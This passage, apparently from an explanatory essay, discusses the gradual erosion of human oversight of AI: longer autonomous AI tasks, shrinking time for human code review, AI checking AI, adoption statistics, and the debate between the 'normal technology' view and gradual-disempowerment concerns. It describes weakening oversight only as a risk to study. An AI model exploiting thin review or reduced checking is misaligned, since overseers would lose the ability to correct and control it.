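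AI systems also work for longer without help. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. Longer tasks give people fewer natural chances to check what the system is doing.

AI can write 90% of the code without making 90% of the decisions, since engineers still direct the work and review the results. Writing that much code also speeds up research less than it might seem to. In August Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), although METR's later estimate was close to that. If a task takes up a share *p* of the working time and AI reduces that time to nothing, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Even if engineers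 had spent half their time writing code, eliminating that half would only double their speed.

Human code review is now the slowest step at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. It is reassuring that people still check the code, but the company has a strong reason to let them check less. If an engineer must review 45 times as much code in the same time, code that used to get an hour of review gets 80 seconds. Other AI systems can do some of the checking, but then people depend on AI to supervise AI.

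Most businesses have handed over far less to AI. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau surveys, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that 16% of US employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of that year.

None of these figures measures control directly. A business can count as an AI user whether an employee drafts letters with a chatbot or AI sets all its prices without anyone checking. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. Both would be much better measures of control than the number of users.

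### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. After a method is invented, somebody has to turn it into a product, and organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from it. American factories, for example, took about forty years after the first power stations to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people's jobs will increasingly consist of controlling AI.

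Their latest statement of the view came in November 2026, when they and a colleague announced a new research organisation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and say they take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the technology will. They see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and want society to become more resilient instead of relying on alignment alone.

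They accuse both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics of technological determinism for assuming that a superintelligence would easily overcome such limits. They also report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents, though that test dates from the summer and developers have released stronger models since.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. This is a large exception, because Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement has already begun. Narayanan replies that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

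AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning it. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) takes a position between the two in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, he thinks the economic picture so far fits a normal technology, but the risks from cyberattacks and biology do not.

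The business surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy as a whole, while Anthropic's figures show how quickly one industry can change. Slow adoption only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues, though, because their scenario doesn't require a sudden jump. A slow pace gives institutions more time to respond, but it also lets dependence grow without alarming anyone. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people whose job is to control AI would keep that job once a rival saved money by doing without such people.

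Narayanan and Kapoor would like to shorten some of the delays they find reassuring. Kapoor and colleagues ask, for example, how to speed up drug testing so that patients benefit sooner from AI's discoveries. Faster testing would help patients, but each such reform removes a little of the friction that keeps the transition slow.

### Harm that builds up too slowly to prompt action

Suppose people hand over 2% of their remaining decisions every month. No single month looks alarming, but after ten years they make only

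0.98^120 ≈ 9%

of the decisions they started with. Climate change builds up in the same way, and so does antibiotic resistance, where each prescription may be right for the patient. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in 1945. A study in The Lancet estimated that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

Like dependence on AI, a drought builds up slowly and has no clear first day. The US government therefore ties disaster aid to a weekly drought map. A county qualifies automatically after eight weeks in a row of severe drought, so officials don't have to agree on when the emergency began. Governments could set similar thresholds for AI, for instance by requiring a public review once AI makes more than a certain share of an agency's decisions. They would first need the measurements that Kulveit and colleagues propose.

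Each step in this process is somebody's decision to use AI, so people could stop the process at any step, which they could not do with a drought. They could also make it easier to reverse by practicing their own skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilots could weaken pilots' ability to recover when something went wrong.

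The freight company could do the same by keeping 20 of its planners at work. After ten years, it could rebuild the full team in two years instead of three. But those planners would cost $1.6 million a year, about a third of its profit, and rivals that kept none could undercut it. The company could afford this precaution much more easily if a regulator required it of every firm in the industry.
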